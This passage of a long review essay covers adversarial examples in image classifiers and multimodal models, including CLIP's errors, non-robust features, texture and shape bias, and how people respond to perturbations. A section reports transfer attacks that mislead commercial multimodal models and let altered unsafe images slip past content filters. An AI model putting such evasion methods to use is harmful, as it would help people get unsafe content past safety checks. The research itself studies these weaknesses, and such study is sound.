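The new first layer works partly as a blur, strengthening broad shapes and weakening fine detail, where much of the perturbation lies. The attention part hardly responds to the picture. In the adversarially trained network, the attention part's output for a plain white image had an average similarity of 0.95 to its output for photographs, against 0.37 in standard CLIP. Nie and colleagues think it anchors the network to regions that small perturbations barely affect. So most of the gain came from keeping the perturbation out of the later layers, which were still those of the standard network and could then recognise most of the objects.

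### Pixel changes against a correct label

Fort found that the handwritten stickers that raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100% did not protect it against perturbations. A sticker reading "bird" on a picture of a bird gives CLIP two sources for the same answer, but small changes to the pixels of a correctly labelled picture still made CLIP answer with any other class he chose, usually within 100 steps of the search. In one example, CLIP had mistaken a frog for a bird. A sticker reading "frog" corrected the mistake, and a perturbation then made CLIP answer "automobile" with high confidence.

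Fort also restricted the changes to part of the picture. CLIP classified a photograph of a bird with a "deer" sticker as an automobile with 98% confidence when he could change every pixel, and with 96% when he could change only the pixels outside the sticker. When he could change only the pixels inside the sticker, the attack often failed. The linear account would predict this, because the sticker covers a small area and so gives the attacker fewer inputs to change. In one failed attack, the probability CLIP assigned to the bird rose. Fort interprets this to mean that the attack had made the word harder for CLIP to read, so the bird in the photograph had more influence on the classification.

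When Fort moved an altered "deer" sticker onto other photographs, CLIP usually named the object that was really there, so neither the word nor the perturbation determined its answer. The perturbation had worked only in combination with its original photograph. Fort presents these as examples and doesn't give success rates. But CLIP's perfect score with the stickers did not show how easily its answers could be changed.

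### Commercial models in 2026

Companies don't publish the weights of their largest multimodal models, so an attacker cannot compute gradients for them. Perturbations computed on freely available models can still work on them. Sen Nie's group tested this in a second paper, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They prepared the perturbation without accessing or querying the target models. The attack misled ten commercial models 77.1% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3, and was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 and 81.6% for Claude 4.6. These models are all older than the strongest public models of December 2026.

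The attack aimed to make the model describe each of 1,000 photographs as if it were a second, unrelated photograph, the target. The model described the altered photograph and the target separately, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success. Chance resemblance can't explain much of the result, because one of the older attacks in the comparison succeeded only 0.6% of the time by the same standard.

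The budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. When the researchers lowered it to 8/255, the average success rate on six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. Amplifying the alterations reveals contours of objects from the target picture, so the models were responding to something faintly present. This makes the error easier to understand, but a model that describes a market because of faint outlines and ignores the plainly visible scene has still described the image badly.

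The altered pictures also lowered average accuracy on a visual question-answering benchmark, from 60.7% with the original photographs to 16.1%. Giving the models more time to reason didn't reliably help. The attack misled GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases without reasoning and in 70% with a high reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no consistent improvement. Reasoning probably doesn't help if it starts from a representation of the picture that is already wrong.

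*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports a different attack with success rates of up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, again without querying the target. The 93% is the best result, not an average, so it doesn't mean these models are easier to mislead than the ten above.

Success rates like these depend as much on the attack as on the model. An attack published in 2025 misled the same ten commercial models only 36.2% of the time. Testing with that attack alone would have made them look more than twice as robust.

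### Worst cases and ordinary use

One can accept all of these results and still deny that they matter for what a benchmark score says. Both ordinary and robust accuracy are averages over pictures, but they count different things:

- accuracy: the average of 1[f(x) = y]
- robust accuracy: the average of the minimum, over every δ within the budget, of 1[f(x + δ) = y]

The expression in square brackets is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. A network could be right on all but one in a billion altered versions of every picture and still have a robust accuracy of zero. Fog, cheap cameras and file compression also alter pictures, but those changes are not chosen to make the network fail. In an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, 51% of answers were still correct after random noise had made handwritten digits barely readable. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large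 reduced accuracy to 0%. The random noise result is much more relevant than the adversarial one to somebody sorting holiday photographs.

This is right as a point about frequency. Adversarial examples don't invalidate a benchmark score as an estimate of accuracy on pictures from the same source.

Borji instead objects that researchers study the wrong failures. He argues that an attacker who alters a traffic sign doesn't need the change to be invisible if nobody is checking, and that errors caused by visible changes matter just as much and may be more common. He wants networks to cope with rotation, blur, shadow and partly hidden objects as well. His argument supports a wider range of tests, but it doesn't justify relying on the benchmark score, since ImageNet classifiers lost accuracy even on the rebuilt test of ordinary photographs.

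How often a model encounters adversarial images also depends on who supplies the pictures. People who want to get violent or illegal images past a content filter will look for alterations that make it fail, so such a filter will routinely face these images. Nie and colleagues tested models on original and altered images from four categories of unsafe content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the originals and 9.1% of the altered versions, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A filter's accuracy on randomly chosen photographs would be a very poor guide to how well it works against people who are trying to evade it.

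The reply most relevant to understanding holds however rare such failures are. Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared networks that work on natural pictures but fail elsewhere to a Potemkin village, and they concluded that labelling test pictures correctly does not show that a model truly understands its task. A perturbation reveals what an answer depends on. If the answer changes when nothing that makes the animal a panda has changed, it must depend partly on something else. A single example is enough to show this, just as one wrong proof can reveal that a student who usually gets the right result has misunderstood a rule.

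The argument is sound, but the word "partly" matters, because a perturbation that overrides a network's other evidence doesn't show that the network had none. In the CLIP network with two replaced parts, most of the layers were the original ones, and they recognised most of the attacked objects once the new parts had weakened the perturbation. This resembles the result of switching off the heads that read text, and it has the same limitation, since the researchers altered the network to get it. The original CLIP, with its own first layers, got all of those pictures wrong.

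## What features accurate networks rely on

If a change too faint for people to notice makes a network call a panda a gibbon, the network's answer depends partly on something people don't see. This could be a defect in the network, or the network could be using a real pattern in photographs of gibbons that people miss. Such patterns may be why the network scores well on a benchmark, which a defect would not explain.

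### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations work by changing real patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry the thing in it looks. Take two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other, and scale f so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

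the average of y · f(x) is above zero.

It is robustly useful if this holds even after an attacker has done their worst within the perturbation budget:

the average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ), over every allowed δ, is above zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that furriness and a faint speckle are each either +1 or −1, and that each matches the label in 90% of pictures. Each feature's average agreement with the label is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker who can shift furriness by only 0.1 can lower its average to 0.7. If the attacker can shift the speckle by 2, its average can fall to −1.2, and the speckle then indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for the 0.8, so it doesn't favor furriness over the speckle.

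Shortcuts and non-robust features are different. A lake that helps a network answer "boathouse" is a shortcut, but it is also a robust feature, because no tiny change to the pixels will remove it.

### Training a network on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea with an experiment in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Assign each training picture a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule (every cat becomes a "deer", for example).
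3. Perturb the picture slightly so that the network gives the new class as its answer.
4. Label the perturbed picture with the new class. To a person it still looks like a cat, so the label seems wrong.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

The table gives the new network's accuracy on the ordinary test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

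| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The second network learned to recognise real deer, largely from pictures that don't look like deer, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that real photographs of deer contain too. If the perturbations had only reflected quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned those quirks, which would have been useless on ordinary pictures.

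The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that relied on the visible animal would learn to label cats as deer, and would then mislabel nearly every ordinary picture. The 43.7% accuracy means that the invisible patterns often outweighed the visible ones.

This would also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar pictures probably learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also most easily fooled by perturbations computed for the first network.

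The researchers then tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. For each picture, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. The resulting pictures should contain mainly the features that network uses. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust, which suggested that much of the vulnerability comes from the pictures rather than the training method.

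This second result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 3/255, the network trained on the cleaned pictures had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, against 3.7% for an ordinary network. At the usual 8/255, its robust accuracy was only 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

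### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

Other researchers replied to Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that a perturbation can add a faint trace of the features people do see. When the new classes are random, the visible animal is unrelated to the label, so the network can learn from even a faint trace. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to such traces. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out that the fixed rule avoids this problem, because the visible animal then consistently points to the wrong answer and a small change can't reverse that.

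*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran trained one network as the target and ten more of the same design from different random starting points. He then searched for perturbations that made the target answer wrongly while the other ten stayed right. These perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations.

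Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. The network trained on his special perturbations classified 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly. For 75.9%, it gave the wrong label that the rule assigned to the visible object, such as "deer" for a cat. With standard perturbations, it classified 23.7% correctly and gave the rule's label for 40.4%. The balance between visible and invisible patterns therefore depends on the details of the attack, and the 43.7% in the original experiment is not a general measure of it.

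Nakkiran also built a task where the pictures themselves can't explain why a network is vulnerable to small changes. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule can solve this even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost half the range from black to white. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes about ninety times smaller were enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust.

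Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they claimed only that fixing the bugs won't remove the perturbations that use a real pattern, not that every perturbation uses one.

Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each kind is. They trained four extra copies of a network from different starting points and measured how far each successful perturbation moved the copies' average output. If the output moved less than a tenth as far as it typically does between ordinary pictures of the two classes, the perturbation had probably exploited a quirk of the original network. On CIFAR-10 this was true of 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Nearly all successful attacks at 8/255, the usual budget, therefore used something the copies shared. The method doesn't distinguish between a pattern in the pictures and a weakness of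 the shared design.

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store features. A network often represents more features than its internal space has dimensions, so the features' directions in that space overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose the direction for "gibbon" has a cosine of 0.1 with the directions of 40 unrelated features. Raising each of those features by 0.25 raises "gibbon" by 40 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1, though nothing in the picture has become more like a gibbon. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that such overlap is enough to make small artificial networks vulnerable, and that the attacks a computer finds match those predicted from the overlaps. Networks trained on similar data also develop similar overlaps, so this account explains why perturbations transfer between networks without assuming that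 the perturbations contain useful patterns.

The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers chose which features were robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, so it had fewer to store and they overlapped less. Overlap alone doesn't obviously explain how a network could learn to recognise real deer from pictures of cats. The relabelling experiment remains the best evidence that at least some of the fragile patterns help predict the class.

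A fragile network may therefore still have learned something real. The speckle was a good thing to learn if the goal was to predict labels on more pictures from the same source.

### Texture and shape

Some of the features that separate networks from people are visible. The best-known example is a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made such pictures for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. They combined photographs of objects with close-ups of textures to get 1,280 pictures in 16 everyday categories, using only originals that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

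Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

The training pictures help explain this. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of a cat. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was still 70.0%. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The small-patch network reached only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose to 81%. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet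 without using overall shape, so a good score is weak evidence that it recognizes shape.

Whether the older networks preferred texture is less certain. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture more space. The "textures" also contained shapes, such as the outlines of many small bottles. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

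Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away fine texture, removed the colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape but leaves many parts whole, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Colour removed |
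|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 depended much more on small parts than on surface texture. The same design did much better with a modern training method, and CLIP came close to people on every measure. The comparison had only 20 participants and used mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified easily, so it provides little evidence about difficult photographs. Still, the 6 by 6 shuffle and the small-patch experiment both suggest that older classifiers relied heavily on local detail, whether or not "texture" is the right word for it.

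*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the shape-bias score. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. On the original repainted pictures, networks trained on ImageNet named the right shape only 4% of the time and the right texture 21% of the time when they could choose from all their classes. Kim and colleagues made clearer pictures that show either a shape or a texture, and recorded how high each network ranked the right answer. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, which amounts to no preference. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two newer families of image networks trained on much larger collections, preferred shape.

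But shape and texture never conflict in the new pictures, so they measure how well a network can use each cue, not which one it relies on when the two conflict. A network could use both equally well and still classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

On the original test, large modern models still have a lower shape bias than people. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report a shape bias of 0.2 to 0.4 for the typical network and about 0.96 for adults. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred, faded and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, imitating how human sight develops from birth to age 25. Its shape bias reached 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the settings, which was higher than that of any other model they tested, including large multimodal ones. Most of the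 gain came from changing the contrast, which produced a shape bias of 0.73 on its own, compared with 0.41 for changing the blur alone.

The version with the strongest shape bias had lower ordinary accuracy than the standard network. A milder version, with a shape bias of 0.70, was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%), so up to a point a network can rely more on shape without losing accuracy.

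Lu and colleagues also used scenes whose parts together form a large abstract shape. Their network named the shape in 36.2% of these scenes, compared with 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15.2% for ChatGPT-4o and 12.5% for Llama 4 Scout, although the researchers had told these three models to look for a hidden shape. All three are well behind the strongest models of December 2026. A multimodal model's preference for shape or texture also depends on more than its image network. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the wording of the prompt can push some of these models towards either one.

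### The same objects in new photographs

Cats with elephant skin don't exist, so new photographs of ordinary things test more fairly whether a network's features keep working. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test, most classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy but kept nearly the same ranking. The two likely explanations for this pattern are harder pictures and scoring that accepts only one label per image.

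*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and others, 2020) explains how the new pictures became harder by accident. Recht and colleagues had matched the new pictures to the old by the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its class. Only a few workers voted on each picture, so a high share was partly luck, more so for the new candidates because they were worse on average. Correcting for this reduced the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

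Accuracy on ImageNetV2 reveals little about whether networks rely on shortcuts, because its pictures came from the same photo-sharing site as many of the original ImageNet pictures. A lake would still help a network identify a boathouse.

ObjectNet, a 2019 test set from MIT and IBM, removes more of these helpful associations. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, using positions, angles and backgrounds that the researchers assigned, so a chair might be lying on its side on a bed. Classifiers of the time lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy. ResNet-101 and CLIP both score 76.2% on ImageNet, but Radford and colleagues report that ResNet-101 got 32.6% of ObjectNet right and CLIP 72.3%. On ImageNetV2, where the usual associations still hold, CLIP's lead was much smaller (70.1% to 64.3%).

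By 2022 the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores had almost closed. CoCa, a Google model trained partly in the same way as CLIP, scored 86.3% on ImageNet, 80.7% on ImageNetV2 and 82.7% on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet score covers only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, so the comparison is rough. Newer models like CoCa had also trained on far more varied pictures, which may well have included objects in unusual positions, such as chairs on their sides. The results are therefore good evidence that these models can recognise objects in such scenes, but weaker evidence that they could have learned to do so from tidy photographs alone.

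### Artefacts and the riddle of induction

A pattern can be real and predictive and still be the wrong one to use. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate over perturbations has wrongly treated every pattern as either signal or noise. He adds a third category, the artefact, which arises from the way a device processes its input. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where the light came from, but it is not an object in the scene, and its appearance depends on the lens as well as the light.

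Buckner's other example is a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. Sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him one when he cycled through a particular German forest, and he had none anywhere else in Germany. An aura was therefore a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. The speckle that helps a network to recognise gibbons could likewise be a reliable sign of a gibbon without being a feature of the animal.

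Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so past success can't decide between the two claims, even though they predict different colours after t.

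A benchmark score likewise does not show whether a network relies on fur or speckle, because each predicts the class in 90% of the test pictures. Testing on another 50,000 pictures from the same source would not distinguish them. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people find green more natural than grue because evolution favoured creatures that noticed useful similarities. Networks did not evolve this way, so they may rely on features that no person would consider.

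To tell artefacts from real features, Buckner recommends studying the same data with very different methods, since an artefact of one method is unlikely to appear in all of them. He also suggests intervening, for example by curing the aura, which would change nothing about the forest. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran something like the first test. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, made by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, in four ways, three of which don't use labels. With the least favourable method, networks kept 79% of the accuracy they would have had with ordinary pictures when trained on the robust version, and 31% when trained on the non-robust version.

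Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. This supports Buckner's suspicion, but they extracted the features from a network trained with labels, which gave that training method an advantage. Networks trained by the other methods might have useful non-robust features of their own.

The strongest objection is that the features people use have no special status either. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to people. Those contrasts matter when the birds choose mates, and it would be odd to call them artefacts because people can't see them. Human colour vision also shapes what people see, as was clear when people looking at the same photograph disagreed over whether a dress was blue or gold. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that, for a classifier, a tail or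 ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

A feature isn't wrong just because people can't see it. Buckner takes seriously the possibility that networks succeed in some sciences by using patterns people can't grasp, for example in predicting how proteins fold. Researchers can compare those predictions with the actual proteins. They usually have no such fact to check for a perturbed photograph, because the altered picture doesn't record a real animal.

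But the objection doesn't make all predictive features equally good. Which ones to prefer depends on what the network is for. A biologist studying bird courtship has good reason to want the contrasts that people miss, while someone who wants a robot to find chairs needs features that still work when a chair is lying on a bed. In 2019, ObjectNet showed that most of the features behind classifiers' ImageNet scores didn't work in such situations, and that finding doesn't depend on treating human vision as the standard.

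## Whether people make the same errors

The argument that perturbations reveal a lack of understanding depends on a comparison with people. A network that calls a panda a gibbon because of a faint speckle seems to be missing something, because a person who can recognise a panda would not make that error. If the same speckle also made people more likely to answer "gibbon", the error alone could not show a lack of understanding, since people do understand pictures.

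Researchers can't compute a perturbation for a person as they would for a network, because they don't know how each pixel affects the person's answer. They instead compute perturbations that fool networks and test whether people respond to them.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues tried this on 38 people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, so that the perturbation could not depend on detail people can't see. Each pixel could change by at most 32 of 255 brightness levels. People could see the change, but it was generally too small to alter what they would call the picture if they had time to look.

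Each person saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". At that speed people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small extra effect can be measured. The short exposure also leaves little time for later stages of the visual system to send signals back to earlier ones, which the networks in the study could not do.

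Any noise might make a photograph harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down. On two networks that they had not used to compute the perturbations, the upside-down perturbation changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the original succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the original. A later paper by many of the same researchers, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

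In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target class more than half the time, so the perturbation influenced their answers as well as making the picture harder to see. The effect was clear in quick answers but not significant in the slowest ones.

People given unlimited time were mostly not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback from later to earlier stages of visual processing may make people more robust. Or people may still be vulnerable, but to perturbations that nobody can find by attacking networks without such feedback. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

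### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people as long as they liked but asked them to guess what a machine had named each image, telling them that the names were sometimes surprising. Many of the images were Nguyen and colleagues' "fooling images", which look meaningless to people. Across eight experiments, each with about 200 people or more, most participants matched the network's answers more often than expected by chance.

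In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this way of counting hides how often people and the network disagreed. They calculated the average agreement from the same data. The table shows both measures.

| Images and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
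| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", same 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
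| Computer-drawn objects with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone guessing at random on 48 images would match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing, because 26% would get at least two matches and 37% exactly one. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on half of the images.

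Agreement also varied greatly between images. Most people chose "chain-link fence" for the image that looks like one, but on 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Still, the overall agreement of 10%, compared with the 2% expected from guessing, is a real effect that needs an explanation.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and rough shape. They showed people ten of the images, each with four labels to choose from. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also suited the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from random guessing. For example, the network labelled a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had all of these labels among its 1,000 classes and still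 gave its own choice more than 99% confidence.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which image they saw. The fooling images came in sets of five per class, and the network was equally confident about all five. Agreement was well above chance for the image that other people had rated most like the class, and below chance for the one rated least like it. When Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like images, agreement was at chance overall and no better for any single image. Images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no easier for people to interpret.

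These experiments show that people seldom see in a fooling image what the network's label names. But the researchers chose the rival labels by eye to be hard for people, so 28.5%, like 74.2%, is not a general measure of agreement. The network's 99% confidence is also less impressive than it looks, since Zhou and Firestone note that applying a softmax step to people's votes could make a crowd look highly confident too.

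They don't claim that people recognised the objects either. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without meaning that it appears to be one. A classifier can't make that distinction, so the label "bagel" for a golden blob may mean only that the blob is more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. Low agreement on such images is therefore evidence that people and networks use different cues, but only weak evidence that the network mistakes the blob for a bagel.

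Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They thought the limits of the eye might explain why. Dujmović and colleagues reply that these limits can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and people easily see such changes but ignore them.

### Unlimited time and very small changes

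Veerabadran and colleagues found a way to measure how people respond to perturbations of the usual size, 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 255. People normally answer based on the object they see, so the researchers showed them two copies of the same photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation. Because the object was the same in both, it couldn't help people choose between them. People could look for as long as they wanted.

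They did this in three ways, with about 390 people each time:

- Both copies showed, say, a cat, one perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less. People chose the more cat-like copy.
- Both showed something else, one with a perturbation towards "cat" and the other with the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- One copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, such as "truck". In some blocks people chose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one.

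Each version has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, the perturbation might simply have sharpened the cat. In the second, people might have picked whichever copy looked more distorted, although a separate check found that they did not. Neither explanation works for the third, where people's choice between the same two pictures depended on the question. But the third version asked people which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and they may have understood that question in different ways.

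In all three versions, people tended to choose the same copy as the networks. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they did so roughly 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and they did so more often when the perturbation was larger. At 2 brightness levels, people in the third version made the network's choice 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

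Someone who follows the perturbation in a share s of trials and guesses in the rest will agree with it in a share 0.5 + s/2 of all trials. This gives an s of 4% for people and about 71% for the network. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the attack was computed on other networks in both cases. Inattention probably lowered the human figure a little, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

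Perturbations also influenced people more when they were computed on networks that use attention to compare distant parts of a picture than when they were computed on another type of network. The more effective perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits the finding that a network can learn to recognise real deer from perturbed pictures of cats. At least some perturbations contain features of the target class, and people are a little sensitive to those features.

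Merely responding to such a trace therefore doesn't show that a system fails to understand pictures. But the shared direction does not mean that people make the same error. People made few mistakes when they were shown a single perturbed picture and asked what it was, even at 16 brightness levels, while a network changes its answer. The trace has almost no weight for a person who can plainly see an omelette, but it outweighs the omelette in the network's answer, and that difference still needs explaining.

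The researchers list possible reasons: people learn from richer experience than collections of photographs, use sight for many purposes besides naming things, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have the returning signals that Elsayed and colleagues mention. In other studies, networks given some version of each have become more robust. People's accuracy also has a limit, estimated at about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

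### Text that people can read and models cannot

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) reported a large difference in the other direction, on images designed to be easy for people. Its benchmark, DecoyBench, has 300 images in a font that draws two letters in the same place, one in thin, sharp outline and the other in soft shading. One image reads "SORRY ROBOT" in outline and "HAPPY HUMAN" in shading.

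At 512 by 512 pixels, ten people read the outlined text correctly in 99.7% of images and the shaded text in 96.3%. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, all older than the strongest public models of December 2026. When asked only to transcribe all the text, the models read between 80.3% and 98.7% of the outlined texts and none of the shaded ones.

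A second prompt told the models that there were two texts, described how each was drawn, and instructed them to ignore the outlines as if the image were blurred. No model got more than 1% of the shaded texts right. The Gemini models now usually returned two texts, but the second was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always returned only one. Some answers had a few correct letters filled out with plausible wrong ones, so the models were detecting a little of the shading.

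İncidelen and colleagues then shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which erased the thin outlines. After that, neither people nor models could read the outlined text, but people still read 98.7% of the shaded texts, and the models read between 93.7% and 100%.

So the models can read softly shaded letters. Shrinking the image is a good test of hidden competence because it didn't change the models or give them any hint about which letters were there. The most likely obstacle is the sharp outline, which the models follow even when told to ignore it, much as CLIP follows the word on the apple. But shrinking also made the letters smaller, and the researchers did not test the shaded text alone at full size. If the models failed that test too, the obstacle would be the size of the letters, and the outlines might not matter.

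The people also had an advantage, because they could sit at any distance and take as long as they liked. Leaning back or squinting does for a person roughly what shrinking the image does for a model, but the models received one fixed image. A model that could resize the image might read both texts, though it would first have to infer that there was a second one.

The human percentages are rough because there were ten readers, two for each image, but that imprecision can't explain the gap between 96% and 1%. Using a single font is a more serious limit, because its designer made it to fool models while staying readable to people. The result therefore shows that such images exist but provides little evidence of how often models miss text in ordinary documents. A good next test would use watermarks and stamps.

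### Whether the same images are hard

All these experiments use images that someone made or picked to cause errors. A broader approach is to give people and networks the same large set of images and check whether they fail on the same ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this called error consistency. It starts from the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, c_obs. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ whose errors were unrelated would agree on a share

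c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a share of the most there could be:

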